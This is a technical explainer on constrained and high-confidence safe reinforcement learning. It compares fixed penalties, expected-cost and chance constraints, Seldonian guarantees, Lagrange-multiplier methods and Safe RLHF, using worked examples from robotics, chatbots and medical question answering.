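# Chance-constrained and high-confidence methods for training safe policies, compared with penalty-based reinforcement learning

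## Limits on average harm, on how often harm occurs, and on the risk of releasing an unsafe policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the system's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation or, for a language model, of each response to each prompt. A policy that earns a high reward can still do harm, and safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent that. Researchers usually start by measuring harm with a number called the cost, which they keep separate from the reward.

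A developer can subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty, cap its average, or cap the fraction of cases in which it exceeds some threshold. The developer can also require statistical evidence that the cap holds before releasing the policy. The frequency cap and the evidence requirement each involve a probability, and the two are easy to confuse. Here, α is the largest fraction of a policy's responses or runs that may exceed the threshold, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that training returns a policy that breaks its limit.

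Charnes and Cooper introduced limits on how often a constraint may be violated to planning problems in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Uncertain, weather-dependent demand for heating oil prompted the work, according to INFORMS's *Chemical and Petroleum*. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment of limits on average cost, where a controller minimises one cost while keeping others under set limits. The requirement for evidence that a policy is safe took its present form in 2019, when Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues defined "Seldonian" algorithms, named after a fictional character, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Users of these algorithms choose both the behaviour to avoid and the acceptable probability of getting it anyway.

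### A small example

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a probability for each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. One run from start to finish is a trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose trajectories have the highest average total reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and limits the average total of each.

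Suppose a warehouse robot must carry a parcel across a building, either by a short route past an open staircase or by a longer route that avoids it. The robot falls in 5% of runs on the short route and delivers the parcel in all other runs. A delivery earns a reward of 10 by the short route and 6 by the long route, and a fall earns 0. The policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing the short route. Average reward is 9.5p + 6(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains the robot to take the short route every time, and it falls in 5% of runs.

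If each fall has a cost of 1, a policy that takes the stairs with probability p has a violation rate of 0.05p. A 1% limit on falls therefore means p can be at most 0.2, for an average reward of 6.7. A penalty of weight w instead lowers the value of the stairs to 9.5 − 0.05w, while the long way is still worth 6. The best policy always takes the stairs when w is below 70 and never does when w is above 70. At exactly 70 every p is equally good, so no weight singles out the policy that falls in 1% of runs.

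### Reward models, cost models and the KL term

Language-model developers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and gives each response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to the other. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% for a response that scores two points higher.

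RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action, so a trajectory is just a prompt and a response. Training then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training and π_ref a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as training favours responses to which the reference gave little probability. The weight β sets its strength. Developers include the term because maximising the reward alone tends to make responses worse, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, explain. It is no safety limit, though: it holds the policy near the reference, harmful habits included.

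Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C(x, y) on the harmlessness rankings. Annotators also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and training pushed the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. These labels are important for setting a threshold, because rankings alone determine only the differences between scores.

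### Four requirements in one notation

With a reward R, a cost C and a procedure that turns training data D into a policy, the four requirements look like this.

| Requirement | In symbols | What is random | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | maximise E[R − wC], with w set in advance | prompt, response, environment | any limit on cost |
| Expected-cost constraint | maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ τ | prompt, response, environment | how the cost spreads around its average |
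| Chance constraint | maximise E[R] subject to P(C > τ) ≤ α | prompt, response, environment | how far above τ the violations go |
| High-confidence constraint | P(the returned policy breaks its constraint) ≤ δ | training data D | whether that constraint limits an average or a frequency |

The threshold τ limits the average cost in an expected-cost constraint, whereas in a chance constraint it is the cost above which a single response or trajectory counts as a violation.

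For the warehouse robot, the expected-cost constraint and the chance constraint are the same, because the cost is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is how often it falls. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write both constraints as a limit on the average of some function of the trajectory. The two constraints differ once costs vary in size. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this with a cost that is slightly above τ with probability α and zero otherwise, whose average can stay within any limit larger than ατ.

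If costs are never negative, limiting the average cost also loosely limits how often harm occurs. When the average is at most μ, at most a fraction μ/τ of cases can have a cost of τ or more, for any positive τ. This bound fails if the cost model gives safe responses negative scores. For example, if three quarters of responses are harmful and score +1, and the rest are safe and score −4, the average is −0.25, which still satisfies a limit of zero.

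Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They describe an adjustable offset, d, as controlling the probability of harmful responses, but in their formula it only tightens or loosens the limit on the average. Its effect on the share of harmful responses depends on the shape of the cost distribution, which training also changes.

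The gap can widen over long trajectories. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an average limit can allow violations in every trajectory, as long as the total stays small enough. Their chance constraint requires a probability of at least 1 − α that the system stays inside a safe set at every step. A developer can guarantee this by capping the expected share of unsafe steps at α divided by the number of steps, but the cap also excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. With 100 steps and α = 1%, the cap is one unsafe step in 10,000. A policy that spends 0.5% of its runs entirely outside the safe set, and never leaves it otherwise, satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected share of unsafe steps is 50 times the cap.

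### What α and δ measure

If a trained policy is frozen and given a million prompts, the fraction of runs whose harm exceeds τ estimates the violation rate, which α limits. Harm varies between runs because the prompts differ, the policy samples its responses at random, and any environment it acts on adds randomness. The training data doesn't contribute to this variation because the policy is already fixed.

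δ limits how often training would return a policy that breaks its constraint if the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time on a freshly collected dataset. Thomas and colleagues write the requirement as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is the algorithm, D is the dataset, and g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when that behaviour is unacceptable. They state that D is the only source of randomness in this expression. Once a policy exists, it either obeys its constraint or does not, so δ is not the chance that the policy's next response does harm.

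The two combine in a sentence such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of responses exceed the threshold", which sets δ = 5% and α = 1%. In symbols, with π_D for the policy that training on D returns:

P over D [ P over prompts and responses of π_D (C > τ) > α ] ≤ δ

α and δ are not interchangeable. Averaged over the randomness in both training and responses, the probability that a response exceeds τ is at most α + δ − αδ, which is 5.95% here. Most of this bound comes from δ, because nothing limits the violation rate in the 5% of training runs where the guarantee fails.

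Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove a guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions, given a solver for the planning problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a policy whose violation rate is at most α. Outside reinforcement learning, Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, discuss guarantees such as a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The papers' notation differs from the notation used here. Lu and Yi write δ for α and ζ for δ, Choi and colleagues write ε and β respectively, and Chen and colleagues write δ for α. Mestres and colleagues use a plain δ for α and a δ with a bar for the failure probability of each training update.

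A method can also use only one of these limits. Entesari and Fazlyab set α but not δ. They fine-tune a language model while allowing the safe response to lose more than a threshold amount of log-probability, compared with the model before fine-tuning, on at most 5% of the examples in a fixed safety dataset of 5,000. They state no confidence that this limit holds for prompts outside the dataset. Chittepu and colleagues set only δ. They constrain the average score from a cost model and use a test on held-out data to decide whether to release the policy or return "No Solution Found". The framework of Thomas and colleagues allows either choice. A user who scores each trajectory by whether the undesirable behaviour occurred gets a high-confidence limit on how often it occurs.

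"No Solution Found" counts as safe, so δ limits how often a procedure releases an unsafe policy across all attempts, including those that release nothing. Suppose 100 repetitions yield 90 refusals to release and 10 policies, 5 of them unsafe. The procedure has met δ = 5%, but half of the policies it released break the constraint. People who see only the released policies therefore need to know how often the procedure releases one.

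An experiment on insulin doses illustrates what goes wrong without a δ. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to compare a Seldonian algorithm with a standard one whose reward already penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. Some of these harmful policies also did worse on the standard algorithm's own objective, which included the penalty. This suggests that misleading estimates from limited data were at least as much the cause as a badly chosen penalty weight, and a heavier penalty would not have fixed the problem.

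### The four requirements on a medical model

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how AI systems answer physicians' questions about patients. They used cases that physicians had referred to specialists, and specialists rated the benefit and harm of each possible action. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, so none would satisfy a chance constraint that limits such errors to 1% of cases (α = 1%).

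In a hypothetical comparison, a mild error has a harm score of 1 and a severe error has a score of 10. Model A makes severe errors in 2% of its answers and no other errors, so its average harm is 0.2. Model B makes mild errors in 40% of its answers and no severe ones, so its average harm is 0.4. If the two are equally helpful, Model A ranks higher under a fixed penalty of any positive weight. It also satisfies a constraint that limits expected harm to 0.3, while Model B violates it. But a chance constraint that allows harm above τ = 5 in at most α = 1% of answers rules out Model A and permits Model B, whose errors never exceed that threshold.

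In practice the developer does not know these rates and has only a sample of graded answers. With 1,000 fresh cases and δ = 5%, a standard binomial bound supports a violation rate below 1% only if the sample contains at most four severe errors. Model A would average about twenty, so it would almost never pass. If the developer instead applies a high-confidence constraint to the average cost, with the limit of 0.3, Model A passes more often than not. The 95% confidence is valid, but it applies only to the average cost, and one in fifty of Model A's answers still contains a severe error.

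All four requirements depend on which harms the cost includes. Wu and colleagues found that omissions, such as leaving out a test or treatment the patient needed, made up more than 80% of severe errors, and that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A cost model that counts only harmful content would assign zero cost to a refusal. Training under any of the four requirements could then lower the measured cost by teaching the model to refuse, which would leave more patients without the care they need.

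## Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Suppose a language model receives a risky request and can either answer it or refuse. Answering has a reward and a cost of 1, and refusing has a reward and a cost of 0. The policy is a single number p, the probability of answering. If the developer limits the average cost to τ = 0.1, the best policy answers one request in ten.

With a fixed penalty of weight λ, training maximises p − λp, or (1 − λ)p. The best policy always answers if λ is below 1 and always refuses if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every p scores the same, so the objective does not steer training towards p = 0.1. The warehouse robot had the same problem at a weight of 70.

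The example exaggerates the difficulty, because every request in it has the same reward and the same cost. If the rewards for answering were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best policy for a given λ would answer exactly the requests whose reward exceeds λ. A weight of 1.8 would then produce an average cost of 0.1. But the developer would need to know this distribution to choose 1.8 in advance.

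### How the KL term changes the example

RLHF normally includes a KL term, which removes the tie. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the formula for the best policy at a fixed λ. In the notation used here it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each λ has exactly one such policy. If the reference policy answers half of the risky requests, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp[(λ − 1)/β]).

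| Penalty weight λ | p when β = 0.1 | p when β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.022 | 45% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 1.22 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 5% | under 0.1% |

With β = 0.1, a fixed weight of about 1.22 solves the constrained problem, but the right weight depends on the rest of the training set-up. It is 1.44 if the reference policy answers 90% of requests, and 2.22 if the reward for an answer is 2. A weaker KL term also makes p more sensitive to the weight, so with β = 0.01, p falls from 90% to 10% as λ rises from 0.978 to 1.022.

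### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement must be met. They say that a suitable penalty weight may not exist, that finding one takes a lot of work, and that a penalty makes it easy to relax the requirement without noticing.

They use a small problem to show that a suitable weight may not exist. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below τ. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x is the largest one allowed, arcsin τ. A fixed penalty replaces the problem with minimising cos x + λ sin x. This function is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. For λ below 1 the lowest point is at π/2, which violates the limit. For λ above 1 it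 is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective. At λ = 1 the two ends tie, and every x between them is worse. No λ therefore makes arcsin τ a minimiser, whereas in the answer-or-refuse example the right policy was at least among the tied ones.

Their second objection is that finding the right penalty weight takes repeated training runs. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its weights active. With a fixed penalty, they needed seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it, to find a penalty weight that came within their tolerance of one percentage point. That weight, 0.221, left 50.5% of the network's weights active. They note that a constrained method can reach the target in a single run. They also warn that too high a penalty hurts performance, but the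 effect was barely visible in this experiment, where training accuracy was 99.97% with 25% of the weights active and 99.99% with 50.5%.

In a more informative experiment, they fitted a linear classifier to 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. Fixed weights of 1 or less gave an average of 54% or lower, and weights of 2.15 or more gave 75% or higher. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the average to 70%. Accuracy was 84% in those runs, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

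The multiplier settled at 1.83 in almost all of the successful runs, so a fixed weight near 1.83 would probably have worked as well. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find such a weight. The experiment is therefore evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight. It does not show that no fixed weight would work, as the cosine problem does.

The last objection concerns accountability. Anyone with access to the model can check whether its average cost is at most 0.1, but not whether the penalty weight is 1.22. In the answer-or-refuse example with β = 0.1, lowering λ from 1.22 to 1.1 nearly triples the share of risky requests that the model answers, even though the change looks like routine tuning on paper.

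Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also exempt from their criticism the classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit. In the example, subtracting w · max(0, p − 0.1) from the reward gives p = 0.1 for any w above 1, even without a KL term, because the penalty contains the limit. But this penalty depends on the average cost over all requests, so a developer cannot compute it separately for each response and subtract it from that response's reward.

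Ramirez and colleagues also answer several objections to their position. One is that fixed penalties fit existing training code and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. They reply that a multiplier fits the same code and added only 5% and 2% to training time in their two timing tests. Another objection is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, to which they reply that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex. A third is that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. They reply that penalties generalise no better. That comparison is fair, but it gives the developer no evidence about how either method will perform on new data.

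### Why randomised policies close the gap

The objection that a suitable penalty weight may not exist is weaker in reinforcement learning, because policies can randomise. In the cosine problem with τ = 0.5, the best single x gives an objective of about 0.87. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability keeps the average of sin x at 0.5 and lowers the average objective, cos x, to 0.5, which is better. A trained classifier normally has one set of parameters, so it cannot randomise in this way.

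The general result uses an idea called the duality gap. For any λ of zero or more, let d(λ) be the highest value of

E[R] − λ(E[C] − τ)

over all policies. This expression is the Lagrangian. A policy that respects the limit scores at least its own average reward, because the term in brackets is zero or negative. So d(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the limit. The duality gap is the distance between that best reward and the lowest d(λ). In the answer-or-refuse example without a KL term, the lowest value is d(1) = 0.1, which is also the reward of the policy with p = 0.1, so the gap is zero. In the cosine problem with τ = 0.5, the corresponding gap is about 0.37.

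*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for expected-cost constraints when training can choose among all stochastic policies. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Average reward and average cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a single policy. The curve of the best reward for each cost limit therefore has none of the inward dents that a fixed weight cannot reach. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

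A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. They describe this loss as almost nothing. That is optimistic for long tasks, because the formula multiplies ε by 100 when γ = 0.99. They also acknowledge that many networks used in practice cannot imitate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

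They tested the theory on a grid where an agent can reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step at each λ instead, it shrank more slowly. Policies that treated groups of neighbouring squares as one had larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful route.

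The theorem also applies only to a known type of limit in a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is not zero when the policy must allow for a range of possible transition probabilities.

Where the theorem applies, it guarantees that for some λ, the right policy is among the best ones. It does not guarantee that the best policy for that λ is unique, and it does not give the value of that λ in advance. Paternain and colleagues say that tuning the weights by hand can be as hard as solving the original problem.

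*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of ties with an agent that moves between three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two places, and as much of the rest as possible at the third. It has two possible moves from each place, and choosing between them by coin toss is optimal. If the penalty weights for both requirements are below 1, the highest-scoring policy returns to the preferred place as often as it can and misses at least one requirement. If either weight is above 1, the highest-scoring policy stays forever at the place with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

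With fixed penalty weights, a policy that solves the constrained problem can get the same penalised score as one that doesn't, and such ties are arguably widespread. For any fixed weights, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, whereas a constrained problem often needs a randomised policy. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, they can at best tie with a deterministic policy that doesn't solve it. A KL term breaks these ties, so in RLHF the main difficulty is finding the right penalty weight, λ.

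### Dual ascent

Dual ascent finds λ by trial and error within a single training run. It is also called dual descent, depending on the sign convention. Starting from some λ, often zero, it repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise its average reward minus λ times its average cost.
2. Estimate the average cost of the new policy from its own responses.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (average cost − τ)), where η is the step size.

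A fixed penalty is the special case with η = 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while the policy exceeds its budget and can fall once the policy is safely within it.

In the answer-or-refuse example with β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, λ is 0, 0.45, 0.90 and 1.22 in the first four rounds. The policy answers more than 99% of requests in the first two rounds, 74% in the third and just over 10% in the fourth. After that, λ and the answer rate change very little. The developer had to choose the limit of 0.1 but did not need to know the weight of 1.22 in advance.

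Without the KL term, the same procedure never settles on one policy. With η = 0.1, each round of always answering raises λ by 0.09 and each round of always refusing lowers it by 0.01. If ties go to refusing, training begins with twelve rounds of always answering, then repeats a ten-round cycle in which the policy refuses everything in nine rounds and answers everything in one. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 0.1, but no single policy in it has that average cost. A developer who stops training and releases the last policy gets one that either refuses everything or answers everything.

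Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove in general that if an agent keeps updating λ while it operates, its long-run average costs satisfy the limits with probability one, and its reward is close to the best possible. Stopping the updates at an arbitrary round gives no such guarantee. They therefore train a policy that takes λ as an input, and continue to update λ after deployment. This might suit a robot patrolling a building, but a chatbot run this way could meet its average limit by refusing every risky request for nine days and answering all of them on the tenth.

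Another option is to average the policies by having the system pick one of the earlier ones at random for each request. This satisfies the limit over enough rounds, but the developer has to store all of those policies. Averaging the networks' weights would not produce the same behaviour.

Solving for the best policy in every round would take too long, so most algorithms alternate a few gradient steps on the policy with one on λ. This adds another source of oscillation. Li and colleagues show that when the objective is linear in both the policy and λ, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the solution. The answer-or-refuse example without a KL term has this form. If p and λ both have step size η, their distance from the solution (p = 0.1, λ = 1) grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at each step, until p or λ reaches the end of its range.

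### Damping the oscillations

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the oscillation with control theory, the study of feedback devices such as thermostats. The ordinary update, which engineers call integral control, makes λ a running total of past violations, so λ reacts late. When the cost drops to its limit, λ is still at its peak and pushes the policy too far towards safety. λ then declines, but by the time it is low enough, the policy is already heading back over the limit.

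For the answer-or-refuse example without a KL term, and with very small steps, their analysis gives

p″ + k_P · p′ + k_I · (p − τ) = 0

where p′ and p″ are the speed and acceleration of p during training, and k_I is the strength of the ordinary update. With k_P = 0, this is the equation of a pendulum without friction, which swings forever. Proportional-integral (PI) control adds k_P times the current violation to λ. The extra term acts as friction, and p comes to rest at the limit. A KL term also provides some friction, in proportion to β.

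PID control adds a third, derivative term, which responds to how the violation is changing. This lets λ rise before the policy exceeds the cost limit, although Stooke and colleagues caution that the derivative term can cause instability. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training under the ordinary update. PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

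PI control also solves the cosine problem, which no fixed weight can solve. Ramirez and colleagues tested eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8 and reached the correct x each time, while the ordinary update either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end of the range. PI control does require an additional setting, the damping strength, which has to be large enough. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases and reports less oscillation than either, though so far only in simulation.

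Even with damping, dual ascent usually breaks the limit early in training. In the worked example, the first three policies exceed it by a wide margin. Stooke and colleagues note that existing convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Each of those policies can cause damage if a robot is learning on real hardware. A chatbot in training normally has no users to harm, so its final policy matters more than the earlier ones.

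*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam, Held and colleagues, addresses the violations during training. Its method uses a bound on how much the average reward and cost can differ between two similar policies, and projects each update back towards the set of policies that satisfy the limit. This nearly satisfies the constraint after every update, but requires a slow search for an acceptable step size. Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods did as well or better in a later comparison on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks.

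*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, is closer to dual ascent. It trains the policy together with an estimate of its future penalised reward, and updates λ more slowly than both. Tessler and colleagues prove convergence under certain assumptions. A common baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, combines a multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Dai and colleagues applied this combination to language models.

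### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but still gave harmful answers to many requests. In each of three training rounds, they generated several responses to every prompt, collected human judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

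Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Because they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, a detailed refusal to explain how to commit a crime could rank low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

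The cost model trains on pairs of responses. Take one in which response y₁ is more harmful than y₂, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The training loss for the pair is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term is the usual one for rankings, and the other two use the safety labels to fix the zero point. Dai and colleagues interpret these two as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. A harmful response should beat it for harmfulness, and a safe response should lose to it. The first round's cost model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly and classified 96% of responses correctly as safe or harmful. In later rounds, with harder prompts, its classification accuracy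 was about 85%. Chittepu and colleagues later left out the two extra terms, so in their version nothing ties a cost of zero to the border between safe and harmful.

During training, Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + η · λ · J

Here J is a moving average of the cost plus an offset d, which tightens or loosens the limit. Working with the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero but makes it change slowly when it is small. For small steps, the same violation changes λ about 100 times as much when λ is 1 as when it is 0.1. If λ has shrunk during a long safe period, the penalty will grow back slowly.

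They also divide the training objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not cause very large updates, and split the KL term equally between the reward and the cost. The strength of the KL term relative to the reward is then β(1 + λ)/2 instead of a constant β. As λ rises, training therefore pulls the policy harder towards the reference model as well as away from harm. In the answer-or-refuse example, this would raise the required λ from 1.22 to about 1.25.

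The share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. The final model's Elo ratings, which summarise people's head-to-head comparisons, also rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These large improvements come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of new human data and the prompts from the attacks, so they don't isolate the multiplier's contribution.

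Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training under fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

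This last finding is a little surprising given the duality result, which implies that, with a KL term, some fixed weight should lead to roughly the same policy as the multiplier does. The right weight may have been between the ones Dai and colleagues tried, as it was in the classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues. Or a multiplier that changes during training may lead a neural network to a better policy than a constant weight would. The extra pull towards the reference model may also have helped. Dai and colleagues do not report a run with λ fixed at the value where Safe RLHF ended, which would help to separate these explanations. Their experiment does support using multipliers in practice, since one adaptive run did better than seven fixed ones.

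The model trained in Safe RLHF is now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter system from 2023 and single-turn conversations. Safe RLHF also states no level of confidence that the trained model satisfies even its limit on the average cost.

### Constrained language-model training since Safe RLHF

Much of the later research keeps Safe RLHF's objective. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images as input, and uses the same logarithmic update for the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on the same constrained problem. It uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Experiments of this size are easy to reproduce, but they provide little evidence about how a multiplier behaves when training a frontier model.

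Li and colleagues address the gap between the average policy and the last one. They point out that Safe RLHF's updates don't guarantee that the final policy, which is the one a developer deploys, is close to optimal. Their "optimistic" method updates both the policy and λ twice in each round. The first update predicts where the other quantity is heading, and the second is the actual step, which uses that prediction. This counteracts the spiral for much the same reason as damping does.

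They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if training can adjust the probability of every response directly. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies the limits by some margin, and a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability. For a neural network, they guarantee only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the solution, depending on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

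Other methods avoid the interaction between the policy and the multiplier. Li and colleagues describe a "one-shot" approach by Huang and colleagues (2024), which uses the formula for the best KL-regularised policy to find λ before training the language model. In the answer-or-refuse example, a developer would record how often the reference model answers, put that number into the formula, and solve for λ = 1.22. One training run with that weight would then be enough. With real prompts, the developer would estimate the effect of each λ by reweighting the reference model's responses. The penalty is still fixed, but its weight is calculated instead of guessed. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the trained network will match the formula, an assumption that Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for large models.

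"Multi-shot" methods train the policy almost to completion for each value of λ before changing λ. This reduces the oscillation, but each change to λ then requires nearly a full training run, so these methods lose part of the advantage that multipliers have over a manual search.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of Safe RLHF's changing multiplier. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the safety constraint but replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning on preference data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. With a single cost limit, the developer has only one number to adjust and can change it without retraining the model.

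## Limiting how often a policy violates a threshold

Suppose 10% of a language model's responses have a cost of 9 and the rest have a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.9, which satisfies a limit of 1 on the average, so dual ascent would lower the penalty weight even though 10% of the responses exceed a cost threshold of 5. A model whose responses all have a cost of 0.9 has the same average but never exceeds the threshold.

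For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the share above τ by μ/τ, which here is 0.9/5, or 18%. A developer can therefore keep the violation rate at or below α by capping the average cost at ατ. With τ = 5 and α = 1%, the cap is 0.05, which rules out the second model even though it never violates the threshold.

The amount of reward lost under the stricter cap depends on the problem. Lu and Yi measured this loss for a battery on a simulated power grid. The cost is the total severity of line overloads, and at most 15% of runs may exceed a threshold of 0.3. The best policy under this chance constraint earned a reward of 4.464. The best mixture of policies under the matching cap of 0.045 on average cost earned 4.455, about 0.2% less. Both figures assume perfect knowledge of the grid, so the difference comes from the choice of constraint, not a lack of data.

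### One step or the whole trajectory

For an agent that takes many steps, a developer must decide whether α applies to each step or to the whole trajectory. If each step has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, 63% of 100-step trajectories contain at least one harmful step. Keeping that figure to 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% per step.

Per-step limits are often easier to compute. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, used them to keep a simulated quadrotor inside a safe region while it learned. The quadrotor's dynamics are linear and its policy draws actions from a Gaussian distribution, so its predicted position is also Gaussian. To keep the chance of crossing a flat boundary within 1%, the average predicted position must stay at least 2.33 standard deviations inside it. With four boundaries, each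 is allowed a quarter of the 1% risk, and the distance grows to 2.81 standard deviations. A standard solver can handle these conditions without simulating any crashes.

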